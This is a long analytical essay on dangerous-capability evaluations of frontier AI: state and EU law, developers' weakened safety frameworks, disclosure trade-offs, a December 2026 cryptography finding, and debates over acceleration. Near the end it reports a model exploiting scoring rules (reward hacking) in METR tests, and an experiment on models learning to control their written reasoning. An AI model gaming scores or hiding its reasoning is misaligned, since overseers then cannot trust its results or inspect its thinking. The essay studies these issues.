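The June export controls came closer to the outside check that the adviser found missing, because researchers at Amazon ran the test and the government forced Anthropic to act. But the researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards, not its dangerous capabilities, and the model had already been on sale for three days. CAISI's examination of the new filter before the model returned came closest to that check.

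Blocking a release may also prevent less harm than it once did. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". He and some other evaluators want outsiders to test models during training.

### What the law requires

None of the main AI laws sets a test score at which a developer has to stop. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and it allows the European Commission to have a model restricted or withdrawn. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable under criteria they set themselves. The code also calls for outside evaluation, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding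 External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act mostly require disclosure. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these laws and the newer one in Illinois as sharing a template. Under that template, a developer's duty to run a particular test comes mainly from what it has promised in its own framework. Because legislators increasingly use such frameworks to hold companies to account, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed those of 12 companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

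In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that will require AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the requirement begins in 2028 and covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, an amount Anthropic took in about every 35 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Under the passage of the law quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements, so a developer with a dangerous model could pass the audit if it had followed its procedures.

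Some federal proposals would go further. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license the organisations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). Another would make CAISI evaluate models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI couldn't block a model, and that a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore delay almost no releases.

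### Changes in developers' own policies

Because these laws rely so heavily on companies' frameworks, a company that weakens its framework may also weaken its legal duties. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these frameworks usually contain, including promises to halt deployment, and even development, if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

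Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause training if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and relies more on regular public risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Similarly, OpenAI's framework has since April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

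Critics had complained about such changes before, when Anthropic released Opus 4. The forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. One commenter couldn't see how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had. The difference is small for users because the filters are the same, but a company can more easily remove the protections later if it has never said that the model crossed the threshold.

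Promises of outside testing are loose too. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the current policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to involve outsiders "as appropriate", and OpenAI's promises to do so "when available and feasible".

Thresholds still lead developers to add safeguards, as they did for Fable 5, but they do less than before to make a developer stop. The old promises may have been weaker than they looked, since they depended on tests that could show when a model had become dangerous. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, warned in early 2025 that evaluations were "not on track" for that role. It wanted tests hard enough that a high score would be compelling evidence of a serious danger, because most existing tests could at best suggest that a danger was absent.

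### Can a result persuade anyone?

In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, Ngo (2024) worried that people were building evaluations mostly because they felt they had to do something and evaluations were something they could do. He judges evaluations by four criteria and often sees proposals that meet none of them.

He wants evaluators to measure something they can study rigorously, with a design simple enough for onlookers to see that nobody rigged it. A test of a single model can't reliably predict its effect on the economy, for example, because that effect depends on how people use the model. An evaluation should also give useful information over a wide range of ability, not only when models are near one threshold. It should measure something plainly worrying, like hacking or deception. And it should lead to a useful response, so people need some idea beforehand of what they'll do about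 a bad result.

The Firefox exploit test of Mythos Preview does well on this list. Successes are easy to count, the gap between 2 and 181 successes is hard to dismiss, hacking worries most people, and the obvious response was to restrict the model. METR's time horizon tracks progress over a wide range better than most tests do, but nobody has agreed on what to do when it reaches a particular length.

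Ngo thought that tests of automated AI research would worry only people who already believed AI might destroy humanity. Daniel Eth, a commenter, disagreed. He thinks most people dismiss that danger because it sounds like science fiction, and that it would sound much less like science fiction once AI was doing AI research. Whether AI can automate research is a separate question from whether that would be catastrophic, but Eth doubts that most people distinguish the two.

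Ngo had cited a well-known forecast, which gave a median of about 30 years until advanced AI, as an example of guesses made to look objective. Another commenter, Joe Collman, thought the more obvious mistake was to treat an upper limit on the time as the best estimate. People make the reverse mistake when they treat a model's best test result as the limit of what it can do.

Ngo also expected demonstrations, new models and minor disasters to influence people more than evaluations would. The events of 2026 partly support this view. Officials reacted to a model that had found thousands of flaws in software they used, which is closer to a demonstration than to a benchmark score.

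Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, went further in early 2025. She said that people had once expected evaluation results to shock lawmakers into action, but that no scientific finding would replace advocacy. She thought most people know too little about frontier AI, and the law has too few precedents, for a result to be enough on its own, so campaigners have to add recommendations, policies and a means of enforcing them. Another sceptic in the same discussion said that evaluations didn't convince policymakers at all, and that policymakers had no plan for what to do if models passed one.

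The White House's reversal a year later shows that a result can persuade officials who had been hostile to regulation. But alongside the Mythos results, Anthropic had withheld a valuable product, organised a programme for defenders and spent weeks talking to the government, which is roughly the kind of help that Elmore says a result needs. The scheme that followed was voluntary and focused on hacking, a danger officials already understood. They would probably have been much harder to persuade with a finding about AI escaping human control.

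One reply to Elmore was that evaluations are useful beyond advocacy because experts need them to know what is going on. Officials who already take the danger seriously don't need a result to persuade them, but they can use it to decide which networks to protect first, how many testers to hire and when to move staff from biology to cybersecurity. One participant thought that evaluations had lost most of their value for governance in early 2025 but still wanted them for judging when AI could take over some of the work of making AI safe.

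Some defenders also think of an evaluation as a contained warning shot that lets lawmakers see a danger before anyone gets hurt. They admit that it would be pointless to take even a small risk if lawmakers were already convinced.

### How much warning a test can give

A test is more useful for planning if it reveals the danger earlier. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) study this with a simple model in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They put danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples, and assume that it rises as AI improves. Evaluators test for different levels of danger and take the highest level detected as their estimate. The model has no false alarms, so AI can be more dangerous than the estimate but never less.

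Let *r*(*u*) be the sensitivity of the tests at danger level *u*. If the true danger has risen to *y*, the chance that the tests have not yet shown it to be above a threshold *T* is

P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with *u* running from *T* to *y*

If the sensitivity is *k* at every level, this becomes e^(−k(y − T)). When the danger is one unit past the threshold, evaluators have an 86% chance of having noticed it if *k* is 2, but only 39% if *k* is 0.5.

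Bova and colleagues compare a strong set of tests with one a quarter as sensitive. If danger rises by one unit each period, the strong tests detect the crossing of the danger threshold after half a period on average, and the weaker ones after one and a half. If a period lasts six months, a government would learn of the danger an average of three months late with the strong tests and nine months late with the weaker ones. These averages exclude crossings that the tests never detect.

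Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 fit the paper's results. The table uses them to show the chance that the tests still haven't revealed the crossing when danger reaches 10, the top of the scale.

| Tests and threshold | Strong tests | Weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity at every level, threshold at 5 | Less than 0.01% | 8% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, threshold at 5 | 9% | 41% |
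| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, threshold at 8 | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, the strong tests are no better than the weak ones because they are stronger only at levels below the threshold. Real evaluators also have trouble at the highest capability levels. In June 2026, METR tried and failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*.

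If all the good tests are above the threshold, evaluators may eventually detect that a model has crossed it, but they won't see the danger approaching, so nobody will have time to prepare. Anthropic could get its ASL-3 protections ready in 2025 because it had tested Sonnet 3.7 and thought a later model might need them. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing funding between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers.

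They expect competition to push developers the other way. As the rewards for an early release grow, developers spend less on new tests. The old tests keep working for a while, so the estimates look accurate until AI passes the level the tests were built for, and the error then grows quickly. A government that waits until then has to spend more money in less time. It also has no record of how fast the danger has been rising, so it doesn't know which level to test for. Bova and colleagues suggest that a government could gain time by making developers increase model size in smaller steps if past models turned out more dangerous than they had seemed at release and much stronger ones were about to appear.

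Nobody can yet put real numbers into this model. Bova and colleagues found it hard to work out how sensitive METR's and Apollo Research's evaluations were. The model also assumes that evaluators can arrange dangers in order, with milder ones appearing first. Barnett and Thiergart doubt this. Developers hope to see warning signs, such as success at the easier parts of an attack, well before an AI system can carry out the whole attack. But a single improvement in training could produce the warning signs and the dangerous ability together. More money for testing wouldn't help much in that case, because the first system to show the warning signs would already be dangerous.

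## What to publish, and to whom

A developer can run a test and prepare its safeguards without telling anyone the result. Anthropic could have prepared its 2025 biological protections just as well without publishing any scores. Publication informs people outside the developer, including officials, network operators and other evaluators, who don't all need the same information. An evaluator can release some of the items in this table and withhold the rest.

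| What the evaluator releases | What it is useful for | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that someone tested the model | Shows that someone looked for the danger | The developer can use it as a credential |
| A crossed threshold | Tells governments and defenders to act | Shows rivals that the ability is achievable, and may advertise the product |
| A score | Lets people follow progress and question the developer's conclusions | Gives developers a target, investors a reason to spend and rivals a measure of their position |
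| The tasks | Let others check the test and reuse it | Developers can train on them, and some describe how to do harm |
| Transcripts of the model's attempts | Show why it succeeded or failed | May contain a working attack, and can end up in training data |
| Elicitation methods | Help other evaluators avoid underestimating a model | Help criminals or rival developers get more out of a similar model |

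### Tasks, transcripts and methods

If evaluators keep their tasks private, developers can't train on them, but outsiders have to trust that the tasks measure the danger. One critic used short task descriptions that METR had published to find that an important part of its original set had only 14 tasks. Those descriptions could also help a developer train a model to do well on METR's chart. METR could have shown the descriptions only to a few chosen reviewers, but this critic might not have been one of them.

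A review of developers' practices, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, suggested a compromise. Developers would share their full tests privately with governments, external evaluators and each other, and publish a small, roughly random sample with transcripts. The sample should be random because a developer that picked its own examples could leave out the embarrassing ones. Suppose a model got a low score, and in 10% of its failed attempts the only problem was a faulty tool. The chance that *n* randomly chosen transcripts of failures include at least one of these is

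1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 88% for 20 transcripts. Twenty transcripts would add very little to a developer's training data. But one of them could be enough to help someone make a weapon, so the compromise suits programming tests better than biology tests.

According to the same review, developers could safely share their elicitation methods because those used in these tests were quite basic. Shevlane and colleagues had worried that such methods would help criminals. Whether a method is safe to share probably depends on how soon other people would have found it anyway. In 2023, hobbyists were about to build agents that ran a language model in a loop and gave it harmful goals, so an evaluator who tried this first in a controlled setting revealed very little. Sharing a method that raises a model's success at exploiting software flaws from 5% to 71% is riskier if attackers would have needed months to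 find it. The evaluator can then keep the tools private but publish the two percentages to warn people not to trust the lower score.

Withholding methods can also hurt safety researchers. One participant in a 2023 discussion recalled that those early agents surprised many safety researchers, although a few had expected them. The participant feared that researchers who kept quiet to avoid speeding up AI would leave their colleagues uninformed, while people trying to make AI more capable talked freely.

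### Hiding who is ahead

That discussion was about what METR, then called ARC Evals, should publish. The team had tested agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, and its published account left out the transcripts and details of how the agents worked. A researcher the team had consulted thought it should eventually share considerably more. One commenter broadly agreed, but worried that developers would compete for the best result to prove they had the most capable model, and suggested publishing only the best performance on each task across all the models. A member of the team replied that they had published the number of agents that completed each task, which also made it harder to compare models.

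These two methods hide different things. In this made-up example, a system passes a task if it succeeds at least half the time, and each developer knows only its own scores.

| Task | System A | System B | System C | Best score | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 3 |
| Medium | 60% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 2 |
| Hard | 10% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0 |

If the evaluator publishes only the best scores, B's developer recognises its own scores on the medium and hard tasks and learns that nobody beats them. C's developer learns that it is 40 points behind the best score on both. If the evaluator publishes only the number of passes, B's developer can't tell that it leads on the hard task, because all three systems failed it.

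The public also learns less about the hard task from the number of passes than from the best score. The best score shows that one system already succeeds 40% of the time, while the number of passes stays at zero until a system reaches 50%. But the number of passes, unlike the best score, shows how widespread an ability is. A security officer would want to know whether one company has a dangerous system or all of them do.

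Neither method hides much when there are only two systems, because each developer can subtract its own result. They also don't help with a developer's own system card, which covers only that company's models, or with a model that rivals can buy. And hiding who is ahead isn't always safer, because in the race models a developer that knows it is far ahead can be more careful.

The main drawback of withholding company names is that it reduces accountability. If the public knows only that some company's model came close to passing the hard task, it can't ask that company about its safeguards. An evaluator could give the names to a government in confidence, but this helps only if the government is willing to act.

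Shevlane and colleagues propose telling rivals only that a model has passed some high threshold, but this also leaves open how much a rival can infer. With a threshold at 80%, a rival can't tell a score of 81% from one of 95%, so it can't measure the gap. If developers report every crossing promptly, though, a rival at 79% can infer from the absence of a report that nobody is far ahead. Other developers' safety teams also get no early warning, because they hear nothing until the dangerous ability already exists.

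### METR's presentation of the time horizon chart

METR took some milder steps with its time horizon chart. According to the METR researcher who described what a harmful chart would look like, METR chose not to colour the models by company or publish a leaderboard. It discussed risks in several parts of the original paper and added caveats and follow-up studies. It also kept many of its tasks private, though largely to keep the results valid.

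These choices make the chart look less like a contest, but they hide very little. The chart names the models, so anyone who knows that Anthropic makes Claude can colour the points by company in a few minutes. METR also publishes a figure for each model, which other people can turn into a ranking. The choices may still affect journalists and casual readers, who are more likely to repeat a ranking if someone has already made it.

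The researcher also considered releasing the numbers less often, making a worse benchmark and doing less publicity. None of these appealed to the researcher in the current environment, though that might change. Less publicity would mostly keep the results from people who don't follow AI closely, while developers would still look them up. Less frequent releases would do more to slow the spread of information about rivals, but with horizons doubling every few months, officials would often work from old figures. Making the benchmark worse would leave it equally poor as a target for developers and as a warning for everyone else.

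### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A stricter option is to announce a dangerous result and withhold nearly everything else about it. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use.

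Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They had told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

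Bitcoin's price fell sharply anyway. Its owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the main kinds in use, so investors feared that the unnamed weakness might affect Bitcoin. CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why* reported a drop from more than $59,000 to about $51,000 the day after the NSA's warning. By early Saturday, before the companies' joint statement, the price was below $41,000, about half its level on November 4, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

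The warning doesn't account for all of that. If $41,000 was half the early November price, Bitcoin had already lost more than a quarter of its value before the NSA published anything. The companies' own statement seems to have done no harm. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes, then fell back by mid-afternoon. Publishing a method for forging Bitcoin signatures would presumably have done far more damage than any of this. The companies withheld their methods to keep them from attackers, and a falling price doesn't show that attackers got them.

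### What outsiders worked out

Experts immediately tried to guess what the companies had found. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the agency's new advice with its older recommendations and concluded on the day of the warning that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common type, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack didn't need a quantum computer, because a quantum attack wouldn't be a significant threat without a big advance in the machines.

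Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. In earlier guidance, the NSA had already chosen the stronger algorithms that it still allowed, so it might have published the same list without any new attack. He said the public wording wasn't enough to tell. But Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, says that on December 7 the New York Times named elliptic curves as an area of concern.

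This is a general problem with withholding details, because defenders need to know what to replace, and that advice helps attackers decide where to look. Attackers would still have to find the attack themselves, but a group with a strong AI model can use it to search for attacks on elliptic curves for very little money. Two companies have separately found weaknesses with AI, which gives a government that wants to break codes much better evidence than the rumours that led OpenAI to work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

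The secrecy also left defenders with conflicting advice. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed but couldn't share all the details. He told people to assume the problem affected anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another widely used kind of cryptography, but Valsorda thought RSA might be fine as a temporary measure. The NSA called the threat significant, but on the same day it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Tangermann complained in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (2026) that technology leaders were vague and sometimes contradicted each other.

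The missing details mattered less to most organisations because, as Hurst pointed out, the remedy was to move to post-quantum cryptography whichever reading was correct. Tsai quotes a report that the owners of four Bitcoin wallets, untouched since the network's first year, moved their coins to more secure addresses within hours of the warning. The details matter more to an operator whose equipment will take years to replace and who needs to know whether RSA is safe in the meantime. They would also have mattered more for the flaws that Mythos Preview found, because each needed its own repair.

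A company that withholds its evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos, also invites the suspicion that it is advertising. In this case, though, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that someone outside the companies, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid. His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and he wouldn't name the algorithms either. His confirmation makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the finding, but outsiders still can't judge how serious it is.

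Cryptographers could sometimes check such a claim without seeing the method. They could create a new key and challenge the company to break it, and a correct answer would be hard to dispute. But the test would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it would work only if the attack were already practical.

Outsiders also learn little from silence before an announcement. A week before the joint statement, Cook's *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026) discussed rumours that the companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to suspect that they weren't. Grubbs cites an Axios report that the government and industry had been discussing limits on this research since the summer. If that report is right, most defenders went months without a warning that might have changed their plans.

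Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, proposes that the government brief independent cryptographers and let them talk to the public. He also wants the government to speak through NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, rather than the NSA. The NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting America's, so it may have its own uses for an undisclosed weakness. The government has a formal process for weighing secrecy against safety in such cases, but Soghoian thinks "the scales are tilted". More briefings would increase the risk of a leak, but they might produce clearer advice than hints from executives who can't explain themselves.

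### Secrecy about results and limits on research

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people should trust a cryptographic system because it has survived serious attempts to break it. Mathematical discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop an adversary from finding the same weakness. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on which products people buy.

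Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in defence of their testing. Her argument does support the testing, but it offers less support for keeping the results secret for long. She credits the strength of modern cryptography to open research and independent review, and outsiders can't review a method they haven't seen. If other people will make the same discovery anyway, secrecy can only give defenders more time. Even the two companies need several months, since they don't expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography until the first half of 2027.

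Openness can help defenders, as another Anthropic result from the same week shows. On November 30, the company published an attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography. Goldwasser says threatening real systems this way would take astronomical computing resources, so publication gave attackers nothing they could use. Valsorda found it reassuring because it suggested that the companies were examining the new standards and had found no better attack. Defenders therefore had some evidence that the new standards were sound just as the NSA urged them to adopt them.

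By December 8, secrecy had begun to affect the research as well as the results. Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, cites a Financial Times report that the NSA had asked the companies to pause their work on cryptography and leave any further research to small teams cooperating with the agency. Anthropic also banned its customers, including the security professionals it has vetted, from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. It admits that its filters may block some harmless work, including the design of new cryptography.

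Anthropic expects the filters to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. But very few customers are cryptographers, so the filters could still interrupt much of cryptographers' work. Grubbs warns that engineers need these models to understand the new attacks, find vulnerable systems and design replacements. He has an interest in keeping his own access, but the restrictions also make the December findings harder to check, since outside researchers can't read the method or use Claude to look for it.

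## Weighing the costs against the benefits

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, they judged that the warning would help defenders more than its clues would help attackers. Anyone who publishes a dangerous capability evaluation has to make a similar judgement, usually without being able to measure the benefit or the harm. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, made one of the few attempts to put numbers on it. In 2023 he ran the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. That summer he argued that the team should share more of what it knew about AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. He wanted it to share tasks, results and even small improvements to the agents' design that were hard to separate from the results.

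His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. He thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. If the cut were 20%, his ratio would imply that acceleration offsets only 2 to 4 percentage points of it.

Christiano expected large benefits because he thought most of the danger in the following few years would come from surprise. A developer that underestimates its model will spend too little on security, and officials who underestimate AI will see no reason to regulate it. He expected capability information to affect policy more than investment. People who work with models every day already have a good idea of what the models can do, so a published result mostly informs everyone else. The people most eager to speed up AI were already short of computing power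 and trained scientists, so making more people eager would speed it up less and less.

He admitted that it might look suspicious for all his arguments to support the same conclusion, since he had helped set up the team whose work he was defending. He said he had encouraged the work because he already thought its benefits far outweighed its costs. That explains why he both encouraged the work and defended it, but it doesn't make his estimate of the costs and benefits more reliable.

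### A day now for half a day later

Christiano's estimate depends partly on how much harm acceleration does. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models and, he thought, perhaps only millions on building agents from them. If agents turned out to matter, there would be many easy improvements left to find, a kind of unused potential that researchers call an overhang. Finding them early would speed up progress at the time, but leave fewer to find later, when companies would be spending far more on the search.

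Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day. He also thought a later day would be worth more than a current one, because safety researchers would have dangerous systems to study by then and officials would be taking the problem more seriously. For technical work, he estimated that an extra day with very powerful AI would be about twice as valuable as a day in 2023.

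If *g* is the fraction of a day given back and *k* is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the cost of a one-day speed-up is

cost = 1 − gk

measured in days at their present value. Christiano was sympathetic to any value of *g* from 0 to 0.9, and the table shows how much depends on it.

| Fraction given back | Later day worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
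|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |

Under his central estimates, acceleration does no net harm, and under the more optimistic ones it helps. In practice, he would still have hesitated to speed up the development of agents deliberately for the sake of safety, and he thought faster AI progress in general had probably become harmful around GPT-3, in 2020.

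Christiano used the same half-day figure for increased investment in AI generally, but he didn't think every kind of progress gave time back. He pointed out that the average *g* across all kinds has to be zero, because if everything advanced by one day, dangerous AI would arrive exactly one day sooner. He put *g* above zero for software and well below zero for more or better computer chips, which means that a one-day speed-up in chips now would bring dangerous AI more than a day closer. If METR's time horizon chart encouraged investment, it most likely did so by making spending on data centres easier to justify. Some of that money leads manufacturers to make more chips, so the investment may give back less time than Christiano's general figure suggests.

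### Do early gains compound?

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 post from staff at the AI company Conjecture, objected to an earlier version of this argument on the grounds that progress compounds, so a small gain now can bring catastrophe much closer. One of the post's defenders gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. If that grows by 20% a year, it becomes $12.4 billion after ten years.

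But if all other investment in AI also grows by 20% a year, the extra money is the same fraction of the total in the tenth year as in the first, and it puts the field ahead by the same number of weeks. The same is true whenever the pace of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is, even if AI speeds up its own development. A sudden gain then brings every later milestone forward only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make that gain. A critic in the discussion also noticed that the "slight increase" in the post's graph equaled a third to a half of the time remaining before catastrophe.

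The objection is stronger if a result attracts people and money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because the lead can then grow. Christiano's argument instead depends on some things, such as building chip factories and training researchers, taking a fixed amount of time however exciting AI looks. Both effects are plausible, and there is little evidence on which is larger. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, described a preliminary comparison of past technologies in which a large advance did not seem to affect the later rate of progress. The researcher still guessed that Christiano was right, and warned that the data were limited.

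*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* raises a different problem. If AI begins to improve explosively at some fixed level of ability, nobody can use up every overhang before then, and shrinking one makes another larger. In this model, reaching that level sooner by investing more would probably speed up the period of explosive improvement, the period when Christiano most wants extra time.

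The two sides also drew different lessons from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to Christiano, several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, but it spread slowly because few people had access to the model and the technique didn't yet work well. On his account, earlier publicity would have changed little. The Conjecture post says that a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it a few years before everyone else, and that this delay slowed progress drastically. Evaluators seldom invent a technique like this, but they can draw attention to one, so it would help to know which account is right.

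### Agents that people can read

Another reason Christiano didn't worry much about better agents was that he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. The agents of 2023 broke a task into steps written in ordinary language that people could read. For the same overall ability, he preferred a good agent built on a weaker model to a stronger model whose reasoning nobody could follow.

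Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate took place, disagreed. He expected developers to train agents from start to finish by reinforcement learning on complicated tasks, which would push more of the planning inside the model. He considered this one of the worst ways AI could develop for keeping it under control. Christiano replied that such training would make at most a marginal difference to performance, and he was willing to bet that models would gain more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools. Habryka still thought sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall.

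Habryka was right about the training, since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily for programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found faster progress in those two fields but no acceleration on another test, in which models have no outside tools. It suggested this was because developers hadn't focused their training on that setting, though it had too little earlier data to be sure. The result also fits Christiano's bet on tools, since models seem to have improved faster where they can use them.

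Christiano had also written that agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. By then models could do a good deal of useful programming, so Christiano may not have been far wrong about the timing. But the cheating is a serious problem for his view that agents were safe because nobody had to train them toward goals that a program can measure.

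People can still read much of models' written reasoning, although training may make this less useful. In April 2026, METR reported an experiment on how well four models could control what appears in their written reasoning, a skill that a model would need in order to hide something. A small amount of extra training raised their average score from 2.9% to 8.8%.

However, Christiano's conclusion doesn't require agents to be safe. When another researcher pointed out that understanding capabilities was valuable enough to justify sharing results, Christiano agreed that either reason was enough on its own.

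Christiano's claim that companies were neglecting agents is also out of date. By 2026, agents were among the AI industry's main products, so few easy improvements can have gone unnoticed for lack of money. The expected slowdown hasn't clearly arrived. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, yearly growth was tenfold in early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. The post forecast a slowdown resembling the one Christiano expected once the easy gains were used up, but even that wouldn't prove him right, because nobody can know how fast AI would have advanced if people had left agents alone in 2023.

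His prediction that capability information would affect policy has done better, as the White House's reaction to Mythos Preview shows.

### A survey of 47 people

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to pay researchers to measure what AI agents could do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer. She thought it was worth doing anyway, but she worried about the unilateralist's curse.

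The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg gave that name to a problem that arises when several people can each take the same action alone. Suppose ten funders consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it is good. The chance that at least one of them pays for it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The funder that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most overestimated the project's value. If the ten funders instead voted, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of a majority backing the harmful project would be about 1 in 7,000.

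Cotra held something close to a vote by writing to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe and had probably already thought about the question. She tried to include academics, policy specialists, employees of AI companies and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI. She asked them to suggest anyone she had missed.

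Of the 30 people who answered, 11 thought the funding would do good, 14 leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned toward thinking it harmful. No one chose the most negative answer. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour, a bare majority. Respondents found the question harder than these totals suggest. When Cotra asked for their first instinct, 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn.

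Seventeen respondents, including Bostrom, let Cotra publish their names, and eight of them let her publish some of their answers. Nate Soares of MIRI had no idea whether the funding would help. He thought evaluations might well create a false sense of security and miss the real problems, and he saw no workable plan for what to do if they did find something. He accepted that people needed to know what AI could do, but would have preferred effort to go into strict limits on AI. Habryka leaned positive, but thought it depended on what the money paid for. He thought adjusting an existing model for less than $1 million was probably fine, but he opposed spending $5 million to train a leading model on a large variety of games.

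Cotra had asked about measuring what agents could do in general. The AI researcher Jonathan Uesato was in favour, and said he was even more confident about dangerous capability evaluations, because they focus more on safety and do less to advance AI overall. Her other respondents might also have supported tests of particular dangers more strongly.

The vote is good evidence that Cotra wasn't acting against the wishes of her field, but weaker evidence that she was right. Her respondents talk to each other and read the same arguments, so their mistakes probably weren't independent. Her invitation also told them she expected the benefits to outweigh the costs. All of them were already worried about AI, and they answered before METR's chart reached investors and before the government reacted to Mythos.

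Open Philanthropy went ahead that autumn, offering grants of $300,000 to $3 million for tests of agents on difficult real-world tasks. It acknowledged that such tests might speed up the development of dangerous AI. It also disclosed that Cotra was married to Christiano, whose organisation had started METR.

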